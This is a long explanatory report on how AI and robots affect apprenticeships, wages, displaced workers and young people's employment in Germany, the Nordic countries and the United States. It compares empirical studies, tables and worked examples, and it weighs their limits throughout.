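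Most of the data also predate generative AI. The survey asked about deep learning and pattern recognition, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. The estimated increase was larger, about a third, for firms that adopted AI in 2023. Muehlemann suggests that language models may be the reason, but data from one year's adopters are not enough to tell.

### Learning by practice and doing beginners' tasks

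Researchers disagree about whether generative AI will lead firms to train more or fewer apprentices. Muehlemann argues that firms can use apprenticeships to build the skills that AI requires, because apprentices cost less than skilled workers and may adapt more easily. AI can also help beginners more than experienced workers. In a customer service study that Muehlemann cites, a generative AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15%, with the largest gains among the less experienced.

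The opposite concern is that AI can do the simple tasks that help apprentices offset the cost of their training. A trainee in a tax office who enters receipts and drafts standard letters is learning the trade while doing work the office would otherwise pay someone else to do. If software does that work, the office has to find other ways to teach, and training becomes more expensive.

The earlier example shows how both arguments could be right. Training cost the firm €15,000 per apprentice after subtracting the value of the apprentice's work. Suppose AI takes over €12,000 of that work, raising the cost to €27,000. If 75% of apprentices stay for five years and the firm gains €6,000 a year from each who stays, it earns back an average of only €22,500 per apprentice and loses €4,500.

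But AI may also make fully trained workers more valuable. If the firm's yearly gain from each trained worker rises to €8,000, it earns back €30,000, and training is profitable again. Compressed wages let the firm keep part of the increase. If pay rose as fast as output, the firm would bear the higher training cost without any of the later benefit.

The German training market weakened in 2026, but the totals do not show how much AI contributed. *Ausbildungsmarktbilanz 2025/26* (2026), the yearly review by Germany's federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, counts 453,000 training places that firms reported between October 2025 and September 2026, 31,000 fewer than a year earlier. Part of that decline may not be real, because a procedural change left the agency's count incomplete. In April 2026, the true number of places was an estimated 6% higher than the count, and a gap of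 that size would account for almost the whole decline.

Other figures show more clearly that young people's chances got worse. By the end of September, 46,000 applicants had neither an apprenticeship place nor an alternative, 6,000 more than the year before. Only 40% of applicants had started an apprenticeship, the lowest share since reunification.

The agency blames the weak economy. Firms give a similar explanation in a survey by DIHK (2026), the national association of chambers of industry and commerce. Of the firms that train, 29% offered fewer places than the year before and 13% offered more. DIHK attributes the cuts to six years of stagnation and a lack of suitable applicants.

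In 2025, new apprenticeship contracts at one German chamber of commerce and industry (IHK) fell by 0.3% in commercial occupations, such as office and retail work, and by 5.4% in industrial and technical ones. If AI were already replacing beginners, the larger fall should have been in office occupations, where generative AI can do more of the work than in metalworking or electrical trades. But a slump in manufacturing could hide an effect of AI on office work, so comparing occupations within the same industry would be a better test. An apprentice who starts in 2026 will usually qualify in 2029, so the number of places also depends partly on what employers expect AI to be able to do by then.

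## How wage bargaining and social insurance divide gains and losses

When automation makes a firm more productive, the gain can go to its owners, its workers, workers at other firms or its customers. The way a country sets wages affects this division. Some people also lose their jobs to automation, and unemployment benefits, retraining and pensions determine how much of that loss they bear themselves.

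### One productivity gain under two systems

Suppose an industry has ten firms, each with 100 workers who earn €50,000 a year. One firm automates part of its production and saves €600,000 a year after paying for the equipment. Assume that nobody loses a job, that prices stay the same at first, and that workers as a group get a fifth of the gain, or €120,000.

If each firm sets its own pay, the 100 workers at the automating firm get €1,200 each. If an industry agreement sets pay, all 1,000 workers in the industry get €120 each.

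| Yearly gain or loss | Pay set by each firm | Pay set by industry agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the automating firm | +€480,000 | +€588,000 |
| Workers at the automating firm | +€120,000 | +€12,000 |
| Owners of the other nine firms | €0 | −€108,000 |
| Workers at the other nine firms | €0 | +€108,000 |
| Total | +€600,000 | +€600,000 |

The industry agreement spreads the workers' share more evenly, but it also lets the automating firm keep more of its gain. It squeezes profits at firms that did not automate, and some of them may shrink or close. In the 1950s, the Swedish union economists Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner built a policy on this effect. Unions would demand equal pay for equal work at every firm, and the government would help people at the weaker firms move to stronger ones. Generous benefits and retraining made the wage policy bearable.

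Customers gain once the other firms buy the same equipment and compete on price. Suppose each of the ten firms now saves €600,000 a year and competition forces it to pass on €400,000 through lower prices. If workers get a fifth of the remaining €200,000, each receives €400 under either system. The method of setting wages therefore matters most while some firms have the new technology and others don't.

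Real systems are less clear-cut. German firms can pay more than the industry agreement requires, and many agreements contain opening clauses that let a struggling firm pay less to save jobs. A fifth is also a generous assumption. In a 2018 review of research on firm-level pay, the economist David Card and colleagues reported that a 10% rise in a firm's output per worker typically raised pay by only 0.5% to 1.5%.

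### Robots, productivity and pay in Germany

Labor's share, the part of national income that workers receive as pay, falls when output per worker grows faster than pay. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2017) concluded in *German Robots*, an early version of their regional study, that robots had contributed to such a fall in Germany. The table shows their estimates for one more robot per thousand workers between 2004 and 2014, with standard errors in brackets.

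| Regional outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | +0.54% (0.27) |
| Average wage | −0.08% (0.13) |
| Gross pay per employee | −0.31% (0.25) |
| Output per worker minus gross pay per employee | +2.08% (0.95) |

Productivity rose, but pay did not. The last row is the closest measure of what went to owners, but it overstates their gain because part of the additional output pays for replacing worn-out robots. The estimates for productivity and for the gap are barely statistically significant, and the calculation omits the stricter correction for regions with similar industries that the 2021 version used for its other results.

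The 2017 version also followed about a million manufacturing workers for twenty years and found that robots lowered their pay slightly. A worker at the upper quartile of exposure earned about €1,270 less over the whole period than one at the lower quartile, or €63 a year. The gap between the most and least exposed tenths was almost €800 a year. People who had completed an apprenticeship lost the most, while university graduates gained. Dauth and colleagues suggested that unions and works councils had accepted lower pay in return for secure jobs, as they had when firms threatened to move production to Eastern Europe.

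The 2021 version no longer supports the claim that robots cut pay generally. The table compares the two estimates of how one more robot per thousand workers in an industry changed a worker's total earnings over twenty years, as a percentage of the worker's initial annual pay.

| Version | Effect on earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −0.80% | 0.29 |
| 2021 | −0.42% | 1.11 |

The estimated loss halved, but the main change was that the estimate became less precise. The later version grouped workers into fewer industries and accounted for people in the same industry facing the same shocks wherever in Germany they live. For a worker at the upper quartile of exposure, compared with one at the lower quartile, the result is now compatible with anything from a loss of about half a year's pay to a gain of more than a third of a year's pay. It therefore shows that the 2017 evidence for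 a loss was weaker than it looked, but not that German workers kept their pay.

Dauth and colleagues now say that workers who stayed at their original plant gained and those who had to leave lost. But they add up earnings at the original plant separately from earnings elsewhere, so longer stays at the original plant could raise the first total and lower the second even if nobody's pay changed.

The 2021 version also does not repeat the comparison of productivity with pay. It reports that a region's total wage bill rose by a statistically insignificant 0.06% for each additional robot per thousand workers, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. German workers as a group apparently neither lost much from robots nor received much of the gain. In American regions, however, robots lowered both wages and employment.

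Industry-wide bargaining does not guarantee that pay keeps up with productivity. The Netherlands has long had centralized wage-setting, yet Dutch wages lagged far behind productivity as union membership fell and governments cut social benefits, according to *The Labor Market in the Netherlands 2001–2024* (Salverda and Hartog, 2025). Demand for labor picked up after 2016, but unions lacked the power to win larger raises. The paper covers the whole economy, so it does not measure how much automation contributed.

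### Union members and outsiders

Unions might protect their members from automation at the expense of outsiders, such as young people looking for a first job. In *Robots and Unions*, Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2022) tested this with data on 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. They divided each country's workforce into 18 groups by sex, age and education, and measured what share of each group worked in manufacturing, mining or utilities. They examined whether robots changed this share differently in countries with more union members.

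The table applies their estimates to a country where 10% of employees belong to a union, as in the United States, and one where 60% do, roughly as in Sweden. Each number is the percentage-point change in the share of a group working in industry for one more robot per thousand workers.

| Group | 10% union members | 60% union members |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | +1.3 | −2.6 |
| Aged 35 to 54 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
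| Aged 55 to 64 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Lower secondary education or less | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Upper secondary education | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| University or other tertiary education | +1.3 | +0.4 |

Young workers did worst where unions were strong, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference between age groups. The differences by education are less certain. Haapanala and colleagues conclude that unions widened the gap between insiders and outsiders.

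But older workers and graduates also did less well in the highly unionized country than in the less unionized one. The estimates therefore suggest that strong unions shifted the burden toward the young, not that they increased industrial jobs for anyone. Part of the pattern is also that the two groups of countries were more alike where robots spread faster. With little growth in robot numbers, about 21% of the least educated worked in industry in strongly unionized countries, compared with 16% in weakly unionized ones. With the fastest growth, both shares were 18% to 19%.

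Unemployment, by contrast, fell by 2.3 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers, and by less where unions were strong. An effect that large probably reflects something besides robots, such as growing demand for a country's exports. Countries with strong unions also had lower unemployment to begin with, so it had less room to fall. When Haapanala and colleagues used robot adoption in other advanced countries as an instrument, neither unemployment result remained significant. The estimated loss of industrial jobs among young and less-educated workers was more robust.

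Membership is an imperfect measure of union power. French unions, for example, have few members but negotiate for most employees. As a check, Haapanala and colleagues also grouped countries by bargaining system. Education mattered most for industrial employment in the most centralized and coordinated systems, which include the Nordic countries, Germany, Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands.

This fits the German finding that robots reduced hiring more than they displaced existing staff. It fits less well with the comparison of German regions, where the estimated loss of entrants was smaller in regions with more union members, although that difference could be due to chance. Countries with strong unions also differ from others in their schools, dismissal laws and industries. The evidence that unions favored incumbents is therefore only suggestive, and there is no good evidence that they left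 young people unemployed.

### The same displaced worker in four countries

Suppose a robot takes over the work of a 50-year-old machine operator who earns a typical factory wage, and the employer has no other job to offer. The worker's income then depends heavily on the country. The table gives approximate replacement rates, the share of previous pay that unemployment benefits provide, for someone with full insurance.

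| Country | Replacement rate | Maximum duration | Benefits during a full year without work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 60% of net pay, or 67% with a child | 15 months at age 50; 24 months from age 58 | 60% to 67% of a year's net pay |
| Sweden | 80% up to a ceiling, falling in steps to 65% | About 14 months | About 70% of a year's pay |
| Denmark | 90% up to a low ceiling, so a little over half in practice | 2 years | A little over half a year's pay |
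| United States | About half, up to a state maximum | 26 weeks in most states | About a quarter of a year's pay |

The German figures are based on pay after tax and the others on pay before tax, so small differences mean little. The gap between the United States and the rest comes mostly from how long benefits last. In the first month, an unemployed American may receive nearly the same share of previous pay as an unemployed Dane.

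German policy first tries to prevent dismissal. Under short-time work, a firm cuts hours and the employment agency replaces 60% of the lost net pay, or 67% for workers with children. An operator without children whose hours fall by half keeps about 80% of net income. This works well in a temporary slump, but it only delays dismissal if a robot has permanently replaced the operator. In that case, the operator may move to a transfer company, which provides training and help with job applications for up to a year while the agency continues to replace lost pay at the same rate. Older workers have often retired early instead.

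In Denmark, the employer can dismiss the operator fairly easily, and the operator then has to look for work and take part in training or other programs to keep receiving benefits. Sweden has stricter dismissal rules, but it also invests heavily in helping workers find new jobs. Employers with a collective agreement finance job-security councils, which provide advisers and training to people who lose their jobs. A 2022 reform added paid study leave, which replaces up to 80% of pay below a ceiling for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. Experienced workers can use it before they lose a job, which may suit someone who expects a machine to take over their tasks.

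American workers can get advice and some training through local job centers, but they have no general right to paid retraining. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal program that combined long training with income support, served workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition but not those who lost them to automation. Its authorization lapsed in 2022.

### Earnings after a layoff

Benefits cover only the time without work, but a lower-paid new job can reduce income for years. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau et al. (2023) used the same method in seven European countries to measure these income losses among people who lost a long-term job because of a mass layoff or the closure of their workplace. The last column uses a different comparison group.

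| Country | Earnings loss after 1 year | After 5 years | After 5 years, other comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 25% |
| France | 20% | 12% | 25% |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 36% |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 27% |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 77% |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 51% |

Danish and Swedish workers recovered best from job loss in the main estimates. Denmark has light dismissal rules and Sweden strict ones, so neither kind of rule seems necessary for a good recovery. Both countries spend heavily on retraining and job search. *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss*, a summary from the Finnish research institute VATT, treats this spending as an important reason for their results. With only seven countries, it is hard to separate the effect of these programs from other Nordic advantages, such as high employment.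 Using a different comparison group doubles the estimated Danish loss and nearly closes the gap with Portugal.

People in southern Europe lost more mainly because fewer of them found another job. Among those who did, pay was 5% to 10% lower after five years in most countries, and VATT reports that moves to lower-paying firms explain 50% to 90% of this decline. Industry agreements could reduce this part of the loss if they mean that a machine operator earns much the same at any firm in the industry.

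Fernandez Guerrico and Tojerow (2026) point to evidence that job loss costs workers more in the United States than in many European countries, partly because industry-wide agreements cover fewer American workers. Bertheau et al. studied seven countries, not including Germany or the United States. Such agreements cover most workers in all seven, so they cannot explain why Spanish workers lose so much more than Danish ones.

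In a 1993 American study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left troubled firms lost an average of 25% of their yearly earnings in the long run. German research has also found large and lasting losses, which nearly double in recessions. These studies cover different years and use different methods, so it is impossible to rank either country precisely against the seven. None of the estimates isolates people who lost their jobs to automation. These people may find it harder to recover because other firms are automating the same tasks.

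### Training and early retirement after robots and trade

Early retirement can hide job losses, since someone who stops working at 58 may never count as unemployed. *Training or Retiring?* (Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues, 2025) compares how robots and trade with China and Eastern Europe affected retirement and training. It covers the same 402 German regions as the earlier robot research, over nearly the same years.

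Their retirement data follow people born between 1949 and 1964 who had a job in 1996. They counted someone as retiring early if the person permanently left the employment records between age 50 and the official retirement age, unless the records showed a death or a move abroad. Some people first received unemployment benefits for up to two years, often with a payment from their employer, a route known as a "golden handshake".

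The table shows differences, in percentage points, between regions at the upper and lower quartiles of exposure. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Robots | Exports | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in formal training each year, all industries | +0.04* | +0.29* | −0.19* |
| Manufacturing workers who retired early | +0.41* | −0.03 | +0.24 |
| Manufacturing workers who retired early through unemployment | +0.03 | −0.35* | +0.24* |

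In regions with more robots, about four more manufacturing workers per thousand retired early, compared with an average of 164 per thousand. Almost all of these additional early retirees went straight into retirement. Where import competition grew, more people used unemployment benefits as a bridge to retirement. Bertermann and colleagues suggest that unemployment claims were easier to justify when imports were visibly destroying jobs.

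The effect of robots is small, but it qualifies the finding that German firms kept their existing staff, because some older workers left and the pension system bore part of the cost. Dauth and colleagues followed largely the same generation of workers, but a change of four in a thousand is too small to have noticeably altered their averages. Works councils may have reduced these exits, since they protected the employment of workers over 55 most.

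The training results are much weaker. The estimated effect of robots is tiny compared with the average of 11.7% of workers in training each year, and the effect came from services such as consulting and research, not from factories. Bertermann and colleagues think productive factories bought more of these services, and the staff providing them then needed new skills.

However, they estimated training in each region by applying each industry's national training rate to the region's initial mix of industries, rather than measuring it directly. The result could therefore mean that regions with many robots already had more of the industries that train a lot, even if no local firm increased its training. Some of the robot estimates are also no longer statistically significant after a stricter correction for regions with similar industries, while the trade estimates still are.

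Robots led many German factory workers to move into new occupations at their old plants, apparently without taking more formal courses. They may have learned on the job, which the survey did not record. Training also fell where import competition was strongest, so firms and workers seem to cut back on training when they most need new skills.

### Pay in firms that use AI

Early data from Denmark, where collective agreements are common, suggest that little of the gain from AI reaches workers' pay. In 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots had not noticeably changed earnings in eleven exposed occupations, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Users saved roughly 3% of their working time, but only 3% to 7% of the value of that time showed up in their pay. For someone earning 500,000 kroner a year, the time saved would be worth 15,000 kroner, and pay would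 rise by 450 to 1,050 kroner.

These estimates do not show whether collective agreements kept the raises small. Pay may simply respond slowly, and saved time is worth little to an employer until it leads to more output or lower costs. The figures also come from 2023 and 2024, when the tools were much less capable than those of 2026.

German industry agreements make a quick wage response to AI especially unlikely. The agreement for the metal and electrical industry raised pay by 2.0% in April 2025 and 3.1% in April 2026, whether or not a firm used AI. A firm's gains from AI could reach its staff only through bonuses, promotions or pay above the agreed rate. Workers across the industry would have to wait until the next wage round to share in any gains.

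Many software companies have no collective agreement, so their employees negotiate pay individually. An experienced engineer whom AI makes much more productive might win a large raise. A beginner has less bargaining power if AI can do most of the tasks the company would have assigned them.

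## Early-career jobs since ChatGPT in five countries

If AI can do many of the tasks that firms give to beginners, it should affect beginners before experienced workers. Economists have looked for such effects in the United States, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Germany, using employment records from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These countries differ in how they protect jobs, train young people and set wages, so the results are also a first test of whether labor institutions affect who loses from AI.

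### Comparing more and less exposed occupations

Most of this research follows the design of an American study first published in August 2025 and since updated, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The method compares how the number of young workers changed in occupations with more and less exposure to generative AI:

**Relative change = (exposed jobs now ÷ exposed jobs before) ÷ (less exposed jobs now ÷ less exposed jobs before) − 1**

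In the American data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by 10% in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations therefore fell by 19% relative to the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 − 1).

The 19% relative decline compares employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, so a decline of that size can occur even if no young person loses a job. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones. If ten move from exposed to less exposed jobs, the groups become 90 and 110, a relative decline of 18%. In the American data, total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, so much of the gap could be a shift between occupations. Young people still fell behind older workers, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%.

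Where the data allow it, researchers compare young workers at the same firm whose jobs are more and less exposed to AI. This removes the effect of firm-wide changes, such as when an insurer loses customers and may hire fewer young people for all jobs. It does not remove the effect of changes to only the exposed jobs, such as a decision to move programming abroad. Researchers can check for such changes by looking at older workers in the same jobs, since moving the work abroad would normally affect experienced programmers too.

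### A widening gap in the United States

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all occupations. But the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

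Firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. Departures do not explain the gap, because the rate at which young people left highly exposed jobs dropped by no less than the rate for jobs with little exposure.

Lower hiring reduces the number of young workers only gradually. Suppose a firm employs 100 people aged 22 to 25, with 25 of each age. Every year it hires 25 people aged 22, while 25 others turn 26 and leave the age group. If the firm cuts hiring by a fifth, to 20 a year, it has 95 young workers after one year, 90 after two and 80 after four. The gap keeps growing for four years after a single cut in hiring, so a widening gap does not prove that AI's effect is getting stronger.

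How people use AI also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude to measure whether people automated tasks or used AI to support their own work. Employment of young workers grew less in occupations where people mostly automated tasks, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of automation. There was no similar slowdown where people used AI to support their own work. They suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge from practice, which beginners don't yet have.

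### Doubts about the American estimate

The table shows how far employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged growth in the least exposed fifth, after accounting for other differences between occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, mainly because of education.

| Differences accounted for | Gap in employment growth | Approximate margin of error |
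|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Accounting for education halves the gap, and what remains could be due to chance. One explanation is that the job market for young graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, accounting for education removes part of AI's effect. A similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, so a weak graduate market probably isn't the whole explanation.

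More and less exposed occupations had also followed different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, when office jobs were better protected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that other researchers, including Iscenko and Millet (2026), found such trends too. By November 2022, exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to less exposed ones. The later fall was therefore more than a return to normal, but the earlier swings show that the gap can change a lot without generative AI.

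The comparison within firms has also become less reliable. It showed a relative decline of 13% in data to July 2025 and 16% in data to September 2025. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the latest version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have since improved their data. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring still show a relative decline, but they now depend more on the choice of statistical model. They therefore emphasize the simpler figure of 19%, which does not account for each firm's hiring.

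The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Another American study, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses different data and also finds that the relative decline in the most exposed jobs is concentrated among the youngest workers. However, its researchers chose this comparison by age after they knew their main results.

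### A smaller decline in Sweden

Swedish employers report every employee to the authorities each month, so researchers can study the whole workforce. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, compared jobs at the same employer, using data to June 2025. Between early 2022 and the first half of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations. The relative fall was 4.9% for those aged 26 to 30, while employment of workers over 50 rose by 1.3%.

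The decline came late, so its average over the whole period after ChatGPT's release was only 1.0% for the youngest group, no larger than the fluctuations before the release. The fall of 5.5% is easier to distinguish from those fluctuations, and it ran against the trend before ChatGPT, when young workers' employment in exposed jobs was rising slightly relative to other jobs.

Lodefalk and colleagues found that young workers lost ground in occupations where AI could do more of the work. They did not observe which employers used AI, so their results don't show whether these losses occurred at the firms that introduced it.

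### No gap in Finland

*AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) repeated the American analysis with nearly complete records of Finnish private-sector employees up to September 2025. The number of young workers fell slightly after 2022, but by about as much in occupations less exposed to AI as in more exposed ones. Within firms, young workers' employment in exposed jobs, if anything, grew. Pay did not diverge either.

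Two measures of exposure gave the same result. One uses GPT-4's ratings of how far AI could speed up the tasks in each occupation, as the American study does. The other uses records of what people do with Claude. Even occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks showed no lasting gap.

Finns start university late, which complicates comparing them with Americans of the same age. Only about 20% of those entering bachelor's programs come straight from secondary school, compared with over 90% in the United States. Many Finns aged 22 to 25 are therefore still students, and their jobs may have little to do with their later careers. Finns aged 26 to 30 are more comparable to young American graduates, and their employment also fell by similar amounts in more and less exposed occupations.

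### Firms that adopted AI in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard instead surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records up to December 2024. They then compared people and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots with similar ones that had not. As in their 2025 estimates, users' earnings had not noticeably changed. Their hours had not noticeably changed either, and average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours are unlikely.

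Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at workplaces that did not. Hiring and departures were also similar at both kinds of workplace, including among early-career workers.

This is evidence against AI as the cause, but the comparison group was not free of AI. About 40% of workers at Danish workplaces with no AI initiative had used chatbots at work. The method could also miss effects that spread between firms. A firm without AI might lose orders to a competitor that uses it and stop hiring, as German factories without robots may have done.

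An American study that also compares adopters with other firms found the opposite. According to Kauhanen and Rouvinen, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that junior employment fell by 9% to 10% at firms that had adopted generative AI, relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired less. The study counted firms as adopters if they had advertised for people to integrate AI into the business. Such firms may have gone much further in adopting AI than a Danish employer that encourages staff to use a chatbot.

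### Changing results in Germany

The German evidence changed during 2026. In January, the government told parliament that there were no signs so far that AI had reduced young people's chances of finding a first job. Its answer, *Berufseinstieg vor dem Hintergrund von künstlicher Intelligenz und konjunktureller Schwäche* (2026), relied on an initial replication of the American study, in which the research institute IAB found no pronounced fall in employment among younger workers or in more exposed occupations. The answer gives no figures from the replication.

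The government blamed the weak economy instead. Unemployment had risen slightly faster among people under 30 in engineering and computing, but these fields depend heavily on the business cycle, and many firms respond to a slump by hiring less.

By October, IAB's assessment was less reassuring. It still found no general decline in employment due to AI, but *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (Ketheeswaran 2026) describes a small, increasingly negative effect on younger workers. In November, the ifo Institute in Munich published a new indicator of AI's effects on the labor market. It shows employment of young entrants falling in highly exposed occupations while overall employment stays stable (ifo Institut, *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern*, 2026).

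IAB calls the effect small, while ifo calls it strong in the title of its press release. But both see young workers as the group most affected, so the January statement is no longer a good summary of the German evidence.

### The results side by side

The table brings these results together. For Germany, it gives publication dates, which are the latest that the data could end.

| Country | Data end | Outcome | Measure of AI | Result for young workers |
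|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | June 2026 | Full-time employees aged 22–25 | GPT-4's ratings of tasks | 19% relative decline |
| Sweden | June 2025 | Employees aged 22–25 at the same employer | Index of AI's abilities in each occupation | 5.5% relative decline |
| Finland | September 2025 | Private-sector employees aged 22–30 | GPT-4's ratings; use of Claude | No lasting gap |
| Denmark | December 2024 | Earnings and hours; employment at workplaces | Chatbot adoption in eleven exposed occupations | Decline in exposed jobs, but no larger where employers encouraged AI |
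| Germany (IAB) | Before January 2026 | Employment | Occupations' exposure | No pronounced decline |
| Germany (IAB) | Before October 2026 | Employment | Occupations' exposure | Small but growing negative effect |
| Germany (ifo) | Before November 2026 | Employment of young entrants | Occupations' exposure | Decline in highly exposed jobs |

The American decline is a little over twice as large as the Swedish one when the most closely matched figures are compared. These are the 13% gap within American firms in July 2025 and Sweden's 5.5%. The American gap that month was 15% before narrowing the comparison to workers within the same firm. The American decline looks more than three times as large when the two countries' data end a year apart.

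Even these two figures are not directly comparable. The American estimate compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, which would normally produce a larger gap than the Swedish comparison of the most exposed quarter with all the rest. The Swedish figure is also an average for January to June, when the gap was still growing. The true difference between the countries in mid-2025 was therefore probably smaller than the estimates suggest. The American firm-level estimate has also become less certain since then.

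### Whether employment protection explains the differences

Strict dismissal law could make AI's effect on entrants larger or smaller. Firms that cannot easily dismiss staff may save labor by hiring fewer newcomers, as German factories with robots appear to have done. In that case, AI would hurt entrants most in Sweden and Germany. Alternatively, firms that can easily dismiss staff may reorganize around AI sooner, in which case it would hurt entrants most in the United States and Denmark.

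Neither prediction fits all five countries. The decline is largest in the United States, which has the weakest protection. But Sweden, with strict rules, also has a clear decline, while Finland, where protection is close to the OECD average, has none. Denmark has light rules and high AI use, yet its decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged AI than at others.

Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that Finland's stricter employment protection may partly explain why it differs from the United States. American firms can "fire and hire" to obtain new skills, while Finnish firms might freeze hiring, wait for people to leave or retrain their staff. They acknowledge that Denmark does not fit this explanation. A hiring freeze in exposed jobs would also reduce the number of young people in them, but they found no such decline, so only retraining fits their results well.

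Another problem with this explanation is that American firms reduced the number of young workers in exposed jobs mainly by hiring fewer of them, which firms in Sweden, Finland and Germany are equally free to do. Dismissal law could still matter indirectly, since it affects how many jobs open up each year and how cautiously firms fill them.

Sweden's rules might contribute to its decline in a different way. Lodefalk and colleagues note that Swedish dismissal law favors workers with longer service, so young people are more likely to lose their jobs when a firm cuts staff. But the law also applies to less exposed jobs at the same employer. It would create a gap between more and less exposed jobs only if employers cut the more exposed ones more heavily, which would still need explaining.

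The contrast between Sweden and Denmark may not be real. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in both countries. The Danish researchers found that the decline was no larger where employers encouraged AI use. The Swedish researchers had no data on adoption, and a Swedish study with such data might reach the same result.

Apprenticeship may do more than dismissal law to protect young Germans. Almost four-fifths of those who finished an apprenticeship in 2024 moved into a regular job almost immediately, according to the government's answer to parliament. Many Germans in their early twenties are therefore already established at a firm, while Americans of the same age are still applying for their first job. This could reduce or delay the German decline, but nobody has tested this by comparing former apprentices with other entrants in the same exposed occupations.

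### Other possible causes

Greater AI use could explain why the American decline is larger than the Swedish one, since American workers spend about twice as much of their time using AI as Swedish workers do. Late adoption could also explain the change in Germany, where the share of workplaces using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025 (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026). But it cannot explain what happened in Finland, because 37% of employed Finns used generative AI at work in 2025 and Finnish firms are among Europe's most frequent users of AI.

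Another possible cause is interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and made firms more cautious about hiring. Sweden's central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk and colleagues used this interval to separate the two effects in 4.6 million job advertisements. After the rate rise, advertisements fell by about 12% more in the most exposed occupations than in others. After ChatGPT's release, they fell by another 6%, which could be due to chance.

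Higher interest rates therefore seem to explain most of the fall in Swedish job advertisements. But the advertisements don't show the age of the person hired, and the decline in young workers' employment came mainly in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates.

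In Sweden, the additional fall in job advertisements after ChatGPT occurred only in exposed occupations that people cannot do from home. This is hard to reconcile with AI replacing office work, because the exposed occupations that people can do remotely include much of the computer work that AI does best.

The mix of industries probably matters less. The American gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and the Swedish estimate compares jobs at the same employer. Differences in measurement are harder to rule out. The Swedish index ranks writers, statisticians, economists and physicists near the top, so it may treat different jobs as highly exposed than GPT-4's ratings do. When Lodefalk and colleagues applied ratings like the American ones to their job advertisements, more of the decline fell in the months after ChatGPT. The Finnish study also leaves out the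 public sector, while the Swedish one includes it. Sweden and Finland have similar labor institutions, so a study that applied one exposure measure to the same kinds of employers in both countries would show how much of the difference between them is real.

Young people's choices may also contribute. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite a Swiss study in which young people searched less for apprenticeships after ChatGPT appeared, particularly in occupations that require strong language and reasoning skills. If fewer young people apply for exposed jobs, employment in those jobs can fall even when firms want to hire as many people as before.

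### Which generation of AI the data cover

The data also cover periods with very different AI systems. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most people used chatbots such as GPT-4o to answer questions and draft text. The Swedish data end in June 2025, a few months after the release of the first widely used coding agents, which can edit and test software themselves. The Finnish data end in September 2025, weeks after the release of GPT-5. IAB's first German replication cannot cover models released after 2025.

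Only the American data are known to extend well into 2026, when coding agents had become far more capable. Nine more months of AI progress and adoption could therefore explain part of the difference between a 19% decline in the United States and no gap in Finland. They cannot explain all of it, because the American gap was already 15% in July 2025.

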